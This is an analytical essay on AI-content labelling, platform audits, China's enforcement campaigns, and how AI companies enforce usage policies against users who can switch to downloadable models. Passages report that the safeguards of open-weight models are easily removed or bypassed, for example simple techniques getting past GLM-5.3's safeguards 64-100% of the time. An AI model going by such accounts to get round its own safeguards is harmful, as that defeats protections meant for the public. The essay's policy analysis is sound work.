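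When all the marks are gone, platforms can use classifiers, programs that guess from the content itself whether AI made it. In *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a study for the Oxford China Policy Lab, Qian (2026) cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on images made wholly by AI but 55% on real images with AI edits. Detectors can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from a model they were not trained on, so they need constant retraining.

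### What the audits found

The best-known audits come from Indicator, an online publication about digital deception. It published 516 posts of AI-made images and videos over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and reported in October 2025 that the platforms had labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%, and TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own tool.

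In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

The press standards body IPTC (2026) reports that LinkedIn recognized all the files from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta, which used a different kind of metadata. Pinterest recognized the files from OpenAI and Meta but not those from Google, which used a more complex version of C2PA. Each platform's score of 67% seems to come from reading the marks of two companies out of three. A platform that read all three could have come close to 100% on these files. The labels were missing mostly because large companies hadn't agreed on a format, and no one was making a determined effort to evade labelling.

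These two audits are therefore weak evidence of how often people hide their use of AI, and they probably overstate how well labelling works in general, because files from open-weight tools often have no mark for a platform to find. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues came closer to measuring what users see in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025). They examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025, and judged by eye which posts contained AI imagery. About a quarter of TikTok's results did, and about half of those were labelled. Instagram's top results contained only 13 AI posts, of which three (23%) were labelled.

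A label can also be wrong or hard to find. Kuipers (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, collected over 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags. On TikTok, where creators add most of the labels, many videos that needed one under the platform's own guidelines had none. YouTube Shorts labelled videos more often, but it frequently labelled ones that didn't meet its criteria and usually put the label in the expanded description, which few viewers open. Stanusch and colleagues found no AI labels on Instagram's desktop site.

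All of these studies predate the EU and California duties, so they are useful mainly as a baseline. Every platform except Instagram improved between Indicator's two audits, before either law applied. If the next audit finds another rise, some of it might have happened without the laws, though the earlier improvement may partly reflect companies preparing for them.

The first test after the laws took effect looked at AI companies. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, done with the human rights group WITNESS, covered 13 companies that seemed to have enough traffic for California's law to apply. Seven did not appear to offer a public detection tool, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognized every image made by its own generator. In the first weeks, fewer than half of the companies appeared to comply with a duty that is easy to check, even though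 they had lawyers and a lot to lose.

The laws still seem to have had some effect. Some of the 13 committed to watermarking only after the laws took effect. More than 190 organizations have signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply, though Indicator counted only 82 signatories to the part that includes a promise to build a detector. EBU Spotlight (2026) reports that Meta and TikTok launched detectors in the months around the deadline, and Constantin describes YouTube's automatic labelling of AI videos as preparation for the EU's rules. These companies may have acted partly for other reasons, such as the approaching American elections.

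### Undisclosed ads in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The best count of disclosures comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. By 4 September, it had identified 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, of which 69% did not disclose it (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*). By mid-October, the number of ads had risen to 220 (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*), and more than 70% of the AI videos had no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

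The true share of AI-made ads without disclosure is probably higher. The researchers found ads through news reports, by searching for AI disclaimers and by watching for images that looked AI-made. A search for disclaimers finds every ad that has one, while an undisclosed ad is counted only if somebody notices the AI.

The 69% figure does not measure how many advertisers broke the law, because no federal rule requires disclosure and state laws cover only some ads. More than 30 states had some law on AI in political ads by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Most of these laws require a disclaimer on deepfakes, so a campaign that uses AI to draw a crowd or a factory may not need one. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for the missing disclosures.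 The Associated Press judged the laws more harshly in the headline of Goldin (2026), *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, which adds that state laws "haven't stopped a lack of disclosure". None of these reports gives a count of the ads that a state law covered, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

Commercial advertisers seem to disclose even less. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection. The company scanned Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI media, which implies a total of roughly 37,000 files. If its detector wrongly flagged 2% of the genuine files, nearly 700 of the 3,379 would be false positives. Two disclosures among the remaining 2,700 or so would still be close to none.

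Political advertisers have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. In an experiment published in 2024 by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, viewers thought worse of a fictional candidate whose ad carried an AI disclaimer. A campaign that labels its AI ads when its rivals don't therefore puts itself at a disadvantage.

### Ten months of enforcement in China

China regulates the whole chain at once. Qian tracked its rules for nearly ten months and found gaps at every level.

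AI companies labelled their output, but several also made money by leaving the visible label off. The rules let a company provide a copy without it on request, for professional work for example, if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the company keeps a log for at least six months. The hidden metadata must stay. ByteDance's Dreamina, which makes images and videos, gives free users labelled output and sells subscribers output without the visible label. Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance offers abroad, adds no visible label by default, and people in China can reach it through a virtual private network. Dreamina's practice is lawful as long as the metadata and the log exist, and Seedance's is outside the rules, so tougher punishment wouldn't change either.

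Platforms missed AI-made content and also wrongly flagged human work. In February 2026, after the first enforcement campaign, a ChinaTalk researcher found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote, a large social network. In June, after another campaign had begun, Qian still found many there and on WeChat. Writers complained that platforms had flagged their own work as AI-made, and some digital artists livestreamed themselves drawing to prove that their work was human. Rednote receives over 9 million posts a day, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of human-made posts could mislabel tens of thousands daily. Qian argues that false accusations also encourage evasion, because honest creators look for ways to avoid the flag and create demand for the same tools that deceivers use.

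Regulators remove few items compared with the volume of content. One campaign removed 960,000 items in two months, or about 16,000 a day, and not all of them were unlabelled AI content. People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, so the campaign removed about one item for every 8,000 videos uploaded. Rednote says it dealt with nearly 150,000 AI-generated fake posts between January and April, roughly one in 7,000 of all posts on the platform.

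Qian concludes that the regulators try to keep violations within a tolerable range rather than stop every breach, and use repeated campaigns to push the level back down when it gets too high. That would be a sensible use of limited staff, even though the effect of crackdowns usually fades. But the regulators have never published the range, and the rules set no minimum accuracy for detection. The evidence that violations remain common comes from people who searched for them, so nobody knows whether a Chinese user sees fewer unlabelled AI videos than before September 2025. Researchers could find out by repeating an audit like Indicator's before and after each campaign.

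Rednote went further than the state required, apparently because automated accounts threaten the human contact that draws its users. It banned or otherwise dealt with over 800,000 AI-run accounts in the same four months. A platform that earns money from traffic alone has less reason to act against such accounts.

### What a missing label tells a viewer

Suppose half of the images in someone's feed are AI-made and 30% of those have a label. Of 1,000 images, 500 are genuine, 150 are AI-made with a label and 350 are AI-made without one. The probability that an unlabelled image is AI-made is then 350/850, or 41%. Without any labels it would be 50%, so a viewer learns very little from the absence of a label. If 90% of the AI-made images had a label, the probability would be 50/550, or 9%.

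If a share *a* of all images is AI-made and a share *c* of those is labelled, an unlabelled image is AI-made with probability *a*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *ac*).

| Share of images that are AI-made | No labels | 30% labelled | 50% labelled | 90% labelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 25% | 19% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 33% | 9% |
| 59% | 59% | 50% | 42% | 13% |

The first row is close to what Stanusch and colleagues found in TikTok's search results. The last row uses a test described in Southern (2026), *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*. The video-software company Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and judged 59% of the videos it was shown to be "AI slop", meaning low-quality, mass-produced AI content. The same labelling rate therefore leaves viewers with very different odds, depending on the feed.

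This calculation assumes that labels go missing at random. Some do, such as when a platform can't read a competitor's metadata. But people who want to deceive leave labels off on purpose. Suppose 50 of the 500 AI-made images are meant to deceive and the other 450 are harmless.

| Labels on AI-made images | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made | Chance that it is a deceptive AI image |
| --- | --- | --- |
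| None | 50% | 5% |
| 30%, at random | 41% | 4% |
| 30%, none on deceptive images | 41% | 6% |
| 90%, at random | 9% | 1% |
| 90%, none on deceptive images | 9% | 9% |

In the last row, every harmless AI image has a label and no deceptive one does. An unlabelled image is much less likely to be AI-made than before the rule, but almost twice as likely to be deceptive. Viewers who are less wary of an image because it has no label are making a mistake, and the mistake gets worse as more honest people comply.

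Labels also help fact-checkers. If they can skip the labelled images, they have 550 to check instead of 1,000, and those 550 still include all 50 deceptions. The rule is also useful when someone deliberately strips a label and leaves traces, which can be evidence of intent.

### Do partial labels make people believe the rest?

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand named the "implied truth effect" in 2020. They showed Americans true and false news headlines, with warnings on some of the false ones. Compared with a group that saw no warnings, these people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. The first experiment had 5,271 participants, and the effect was small.

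A second experiment asked 1,568 participants which headlines they would consider sharing. Without warnings, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines carried a warning, they would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without one. If these rates stayed the same however many headlines had warnings, a platform would have to put warnings on about 32% of false headlines before the warnings reduced overall sharing of false headlines. The rates would probably change, because people have less reason to trust headlines without warnings when warnings are rare, but the calculation shows how low coverage could cancel the benefit.

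Other researchers have not always found the effect. In an experiment published the same year, Katherine Clayton and colleagues also tagged false headlines, and the tags did not change how accurate people thought the untagged headlines were.

Unlike a fact-checker's warning, an AI label describes how a picture was made, and AI-made pictures can illustrate true claims. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, a 2025 study by Sandra Höltervennhoff, Jonas Ricker and colleagues, asked more than 1,300 people in the US and the EU to judge accurate and inaccurate claims accompanied by either AI-made or human-made images. Labels on AI images made people less inclined to believe inaccurate claims, as intended, but also accurate ones. When other images in the set had labels, people also found inaccurate claims with human-made images more credible.

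The last result is a new form of the implied truth effect. Better compliance can't fix it, because the human-made pictures were correctly left unlabelled. Participants seem to have treated "not made by AI" as if it meant "true", but an old photograph with a false caption can mislead people as well as a deepfake can.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found a similar loss of belief in true content in 2024, among about 5,000 people in the US and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling the headline false.

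These are survey experiments in which participants look at every item and its label. On a real platform, many people would scroll past both. Kuipers found that TikTok videos with an AI label had a higher median view count than those without. This doesn't suggest that viewers avoid labelled videos, though creators who label their work may differ in other ways too. Maurice Jakesch, a social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar cited by IPTC, warns only that incomplete labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust", which seems a fair summary of the evidence so far.

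### Dismissing real footage as fake

Deepfakes also help people who want to deny something real. The more people know about convincing fakes, the easier it is for someone caught on camera to claim that the recording is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for instance, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport was AI-made, although thousands of people had been there.

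Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the liar's dividend, the benefit politicians get from calling true stories fake, in five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read a made-up response from the politician involved. Calling the story misinformation won back some support and worked better than apologizing or saying nothing. This worked against written reports but largely failed against video. The experiments date from before AI could produce convincing video on demand, so the tactic may now work against video too.

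Warnings about fakes can make people doubt real content. In experiments by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow, warning people about deepfakes made them disbelieve real political videos and did not help them spot deepfakes. Clayton and colleagues likewise found that a general warning about misleading content reduced belief in true headlines.

Labels could make it harder or easier for politicians to dismiss real videos as fake. If viewers trusted platforms to label nearly all AI content, a politician who called an unlabelled video fake would have to explain why it had no label. When platforms label only a third of it, the politician can reply that most AI content has no label. False labels are more dangerous, because a platform that tags a real video as suspected AI supports the lie. Regulators who push platforms to catch every unlabelled AI video, as China's campaigns do, should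 therefore also count how often platforms mislabel genuine footage.

### When silence becomes suspicious

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, worked out what to infer when someone says nothing. Suppose sellers' goods range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each seller knows the quality of their goods and can prove it for free, nobody can fake a proof, and buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth. If no seller offered proof, buyers would pay 50, so every seller with goods above 50 would gain by proving their quality. The remaining goods would then average 25, so sellers between 25 and 50 would prove theirs too, and so on down the scale. In the end, only the seller with the worst goods has nothing to gain from proof, so buyers rightly infer that a seller who offers none has the worst goods.

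The argument breaks down if proof is costly. If it costs 10, sellers whose goods are worth less than 20 don't offer it. Buyers then pay 10 for unproved goods, and a seller whose goods are worth 20 would also be left with 10 after paying for proof.

It also breaks down if some honest sellers can't prove their quality, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose a quarter of sellers, spread evenly over all qualities, have no proof. Then everyone below 33 who could prove their quality prefers to stay silent. Half of the silent sellers have no proof and average 50, and the other half are hiding low quality and average about 17, so buyers pay 33. If only 1% of sellers lacked proof, only those below about 9 would gain by staying silent. In general, when a share *p* of sellers can't prove their quality, the others gain by staying silent if they are below √*p*/(1 + √*p*) of the scale.

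People who post AI-generated pictures usually don't want to label them, so the law has to require labels. But an honest publisher would gladly attach proof that a picture came from a camera. A newspaper can use a camera that signs each photograph as it is taken, and keep the signed record through every edit.

Suppose again that half of 1,000 images are AI-made, but now the genuine ones carry proof. If 30% of the genuine images have it, an image without proof is AI-made with probability 500/850, or 59%. If 90% have it, the probability is 500/550, or 91%. A deceiver gains nothing by leaving the proof off, because its absence is what arouses suspicion. He would have to forge a signature, or photograph a fake picture on a screen with a camera that signs its photos, which is more work than cropping out a label.

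A picture with no proof of origin becomes suspicious when nearly all honest publishers can prove where their pictures came from and that proof reaches the viewer. Neither condition holds yet. Most people's photographs have no signature, and platforms that strip or ignore metadata leave many honest publishers with no proof to show, which makes dishonest ones harder to spot. California's coming duties for platforms and camera makers will partly address both problems. Large platforms will have to show users what a file's provenance data contain, such as the name of the AI system or camera that made it, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

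Viewers also have to notice when a label is missing. In laboratory games run by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people were not sceptical enough when a sender withheld a number, and they overestimated it. Film studios seem to benefit from the same lack of scepticism. A study by Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that films withheld from critics before release earned 10% to 30% more than similar films that critics had reviewed. If cinema-goers don't grow suspicious when reviews are missing, users scrolling through videos probably won't ask why one of them lacks a signature.

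This is a reason to tell viewers when information is missing instead of expecting them to infer it. A platform could write "origin unknown" on every picture without provenance data. The experiment by Pennycook and colleagues supports this. When true headlines carried a "verified" mark, it was clear that the unmarked ones had not been checked, and the implied truth effect vanished and even reversed slightly.

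The strongest case for labels is therefore that they help honest publishers. A news agency, scientist or campaign that wants people to believe its pictures needs a shared format for proof and platforms that display it. A labelling law can force companies to build both, even if deceivers never comply. WITNESS wants the EU's labels to record a file's origin and later changes, rather than only mark it as AI-made. A California bill, SB 1000, would have defined provenance data in much the same way, according to a State Assembly analysis.

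The case that labels mislead is strongest under current conditions, where around a third to two-thirds of AI content is labelled and everything else is left blank. Viewers learn something about a picture from its label and should infer nothing when there isn't one, but the experiments suggest that some people will trust unlabelled pictures more.

If proof of origin became common, it would harm people whose genuine images lack it. In the example where 90% of genuine images carry proof, the other 10% look just like the fakes, and a viewer who judges by probability will dismiss them. These images would come disproportionately from people with old phones, and from witnesses who removed the data to protect themselves from their own government. Publishers could vouch for some of the images, as newspapers have long done for anonymous sources, but only if the people who took them can reach a publisher.

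## What do usage policies achieve when users can break them or go elsewhere?

An AI company can inspect only what people do on its own service, whereas a social media platform can inspect any picture posted on it, labelled or not. Someone the AI company bans can sign up with a competitor or download a model that no company controls. A usage policy may therefore work well on the company's own service but prevent little harm if people who are banned do the same thing elsewhere.

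### How a company enforces its own rules

AI companies rely on closing accounts far more than on the courts. For its Gemini models, Google uses classifiers to look for misuse, builds protections into the models, and can disable accounts. Anthropic also acts on reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

Companies pass some cases to the authorities. American law requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026, including 12,614 in which software had matched a file to a known image. For most other crimes, companies decide for themselves whom to tell. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based group that used ChatGPT for investment,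 romance and gambling scams. OpenAI investigated after a lead from WhatsApp and later shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

Companies seldom sue users who break their policies. Microsoft sued over the stolen credentials, but those defendants were selling access to others. An ordinary user's violation rarely costs the company enough to justify a lawsuit, and the user may have signed up under a false name.

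A developer that publishes a model's weights can also forbid certain uses, in the licence that comes with the download. Meta does this for its Llama models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military use, which the licence terms prohibited. Meta called the use unauthorized, but it had no account to close. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but anyone with the weights can often undo this easily. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

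Some developers do little to prevent misuse. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Other downloadable models have licences that allow almost any use, so a user who misuses them may break the law but doesn't break any agreement with the developer.

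### What a count of bans can show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as in the previous six months. Earlier editions of its transparency page, including *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its predecessor, *Platform Security* (2025), give the totals for earlier periods.

| Period | Accounts that Anthropic banned |
| --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million |
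| January–June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million |

The jump could mean that misuse rose sharply, but it could also mean that Anthropic had more users, detected more of the existing misuse, or began removing a type of account it used to leave alone. A falling count would be just as ambiguous, since fewer people might be breaking the rules or they might have learned to hide it.

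The total also mixes serious and trivial breaches. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country as a reason for a ban, so a student in Shanghai who uses Claude for homework counts the same as a fraudster. The total also counts accounts instead of people. If each banned person had ten accounts banned, the 11.4 million bans would represent 1.14 million people.

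Appeals give a partial measure of mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the 398,000 appealed. In the second half of 2024, it reversed about 4%. Only about 3.5% of banned accounts led to an appeal in 2026, so nobody outside the company can say how many bans were wrong. If people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The real number is probably much lower, because people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal.

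OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). One network can include many accounts, so this figure can't be compared with Anthropic's. The case studies are more informative than the total. In the company's view, these groups mostly used AI to speed up methods they already had, and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models. If so, a ban would slow a scammer down, which is a real but limited gain.

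Enforcement also lets the company learn what its worst users are doing. In one case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user described tactics for harassing critics of the Chinese government, and OpenAI's investigators then found matching activity elsewhere on the internet. If the same person had used a downloadable model on a private computer, the investigators would have learned nothing. A ban that drives someone to such a model therefore stops the company from seeing what they do, much as limits on chip rental would leave American intelligence agencies with less information about foreign customers.

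### Does crime simply move?

Displacement happens when a rule moves a forbidden activity to another place, tool or method. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, reviews 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as better lighting or security cameras. The studies contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, and it had in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies where the amounts could be compared, the crime that moved to other areas was usually less than the crime the measure had prevented. These results are more encouraging than the view once widely held by police and criminologists, who expected displacement to cancel most of the benefit of guarding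 a particular place.

Later reviews support this. In 2011 Bowers and colleagues pooled studies of police operations aimed at small areas and found no significant change in the surrounding areas, though those areas tended to improve slightly. In 2019 Anthony Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of extra policing in crime hot spots and found that nearby areas tended to benefit.

When offenders don't switch to another crime, it is mainly because the alternative is less convenient. After West Germany began fining motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet, an impulsive thief without one could no longer ride off unnoticed. Pat Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and David Elliott reported in 1989 that motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose by only a few thousand. Most of the thieves apparently wanted that motorcycle at that moment, and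 few thought it worth learning to steal cars.

A large experiment in Bogotá was less reassuring. Christopher Blattman and colleagues helped the city randomly assign extra police patrols and better street services across 1,919 street segments. Property crime seemed to move to nearby streets. Homicide and rape may have fallen across the city, though the evidence was only suggestive. One explanation is that people who steal for a living plan ahead and can switch to another street, which people acting in anger don't do.

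### When another model is a click away

These studies mostly looked for crime that had moved a few streets away. Switching AI models takes less effort than walking that far, and much AI misuse is planned for profit, like the property crime in Bogotá. So the criminology probably makes usage policies look more effective than they are.

Groups banned by one AI provider may not even need to move to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some of these groups already use different AI models at different stages of their work. For them, a ban removes only one of several tools. In an earlier case, OpenAI reported that a probably Russian influence operation returned after OpenAI had acted against it, and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators.

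There are also signs that the effort of evading a policy still matters. Most criminals can't build their own models and depend on established services like Gemini, according to Security Affairs' *Google*. Xanthorox, offered to them as a private model for crime, turned out to be a set of commercial and open-source tools. Sellers also trade stolen access to AI services. People who pay for these products evidently find it hard to get around the policies on their own. If companies share what they learn, as WhatsApp did with OpenAI, a ban by one could also lead to bans by others. This would be a diffusion of benefits, but nobody has measured it. Each company sees only its own users, whereas Guerette and Bowers could use police records for neighbouring areas.

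How much harm a policy prevents depends on how many people switch to an alternative and how good that alternative is. Suppose a company bans 900 opportunists and 100 determined evaders, and 20% of the opportunists and 95% of the determined evaders move to a downloadable model. Let *q* be the harm they do with that model as a share of what they would have done with the original. The ban then prevents a fraction 1 − 0.2*q* of the opportunists' harm and 1 − 0.95*q* of the determined evaders' harm.

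| Harm done with the downloadable model, relative to the original (*q*) | Share of harm prevented if everyone does equal harm | Share prevented if each determined evader does 100 times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 86% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 78% | 29% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 11% |

These hypothetical numbers suggest that a usage policy remains useful against spam and petty fraud even when an equally good model is freely available. Against a few dangerous users, its usefulness depends heavily on downloadable models being worse.

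### How far behind are downloadable models?

Researchers usually measure how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones by the time since a closed model first matched the best downloadable model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model then available scored 368.

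| Who measured it | What they measured | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The two Epoch figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The gap changes from week to week. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and then grew by a day each day because nobody published a better downloadable model. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed. All these estimates leave out unreleased models.

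Price does not keep users away from downloadable models either. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with each of two Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

### Using the delay

A policy that keeps a dangerous ability from the public for six months is useful mainly if defenders use that time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. It gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September a downloadable model, GLM-5.3, had similarly strong abilities. In the paper's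 simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks all failed against Anthropic's protected models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI and AISI, which don't sell models, also found that downloadable models were only months behind the leading ones.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 for each of six releases. Shortly before that report, companies had disclosed so many serious vulnerabilities that some people spoke of a "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took reports of strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.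 The strain also suggests that a few months were not enough to repair everything.

Delay helps more in some fields than in others. A software company can fix many flaws in six months, but a bank can't make its customers immune to scams in that time, and new vaccines usually take longer. Where the better model wins, defenders keep a lasting advantage if attackers' models are always six months older. But if a certain level of ability is enough to cause a disaster, whatever models others have, the policy only postpones the date when everyone can get that ability.

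### One model, two sets of rules

A policy for the general public has trouble with requests that are useful to both legitimate and malicious users. A hospital's security staff and a criminal may both ask for help finding weak points in a network. Tiered access separates them by who they are. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

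Suppose 10,000 people want help finding software flaws, and 500 of them are attackers. A policy that treats everyone the same either refuses all 9,500 defenders or helps all 500 attackers. If vetting admitted 60% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers, the policy would help 5,700 defenders and 10 attackers. But it would also refuse 3,800 defenders, many of them probably volunteers and small firms without the paperwork to prove what they do.

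An attacker can still try to get in through a front company or a stolen login, as chip smugglers and the defendants in Microsoft's lawsuit allegedly did. But the AI company has far fewer vetted customers than public users, so it can watch each one more closely. A vetted customer also usually has more to lose than someone who can open a new free account in minutes.

Limiting some abilities to a vetted version also works only until downloadable models catch up. After that, refusing access to a small security firm no longer keeps those abilities from criminals. Anthropic can respond by letting the public version do what downloadable models already can and reserving only the newest abilities for the vetted version.

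### Terms against distillation

The terms of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, a rule that matters mainly to the AI companies themselves. It covers distillation when the result is a competing model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains another model on the question-answer pairs. The technique is common, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

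In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies of breaking such terms on an industrial scale. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly concealed this by using resellers and spreading their requests over many accounts and providers.

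Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in November. The US agencies also call it legitimate and useful, so the two sides disagree less about the technique than about how the companies got access. Companies outside China do this too. Google (2026) said it had stopped frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' abilities.

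Some details of the accusation are weak. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by copying from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. Either the dates are wrong or the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download under a permissive licence, so learning from its outputs would hardly be a breach. These problems don't refute the main charge, but they make it harder to tell how much of the copying was forbidden.

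The terms gave the American companies the right to close accounts and to sue for breach of contract. A lawsuit would be slow, and an American court can't easily collect from a company whose money is in China. The contract also doesn't bind people who later download the copied model, because they never agreed to it. In practice, the companies relied on bans. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a busy programmer. If Anthropic had caught each account twice as fast, the three companies would have needed about 24,000 more. At an invented price of $20 each, the extra accounts would have cost $480,000, very little for companies that spend many millions on training.

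The agencies advise AI companies to go beyond bans by detecting unusual patterns of use and sharing information, so that they can spot a campaign spread thinly over several providers. They also advise subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This could hurt a copier more than a ban, because a developer who doesn't notice the bad answers will train on them. But the agencies also report that the Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they receive. AI companies will also sometimes suspect the wrong people. A customer who loses an account can appeal, as hundreds of thousands did to Anthropic, but one who receives slightly wrong answers may never find out.

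Enforcement also has to be fast. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Raschka, Fable 5 was available by about 9 June 2026, and Moonshot had announced it would publish K3's weights at the end of July. That left Moonshot about seven weeks to collect the data and train on it.

Terms against distillation also affect how well the other terms work. If distillation keeps Chinese models close behind, stopping it would lengthen the delay that usage policies depend on. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The accusation has not visibly widened the gap so far. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when Moonshot published its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro,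 published two months after the agencies made the accusation public, was 64 days behind, though Moonshot may have collected much of its data before then.

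## When does a leaking rule do more harm than no rule?

A usage policy that only sends people to an equally good model elsewhere prevents little harm, but it may not hurt anyone either. A leaking rule is worse than no rule only if it makes somebody behave worse than they otherwise would, or if its burdens outweigh the harm it prevents.

### Honest firms and their rivals

Suppose ten companies each sell 100 units of an AI service, and a new rule requires a safety check that costs $8 a unit. Five companies do the check. The other five skip it, charge less and take some of the compliant companies' customers.

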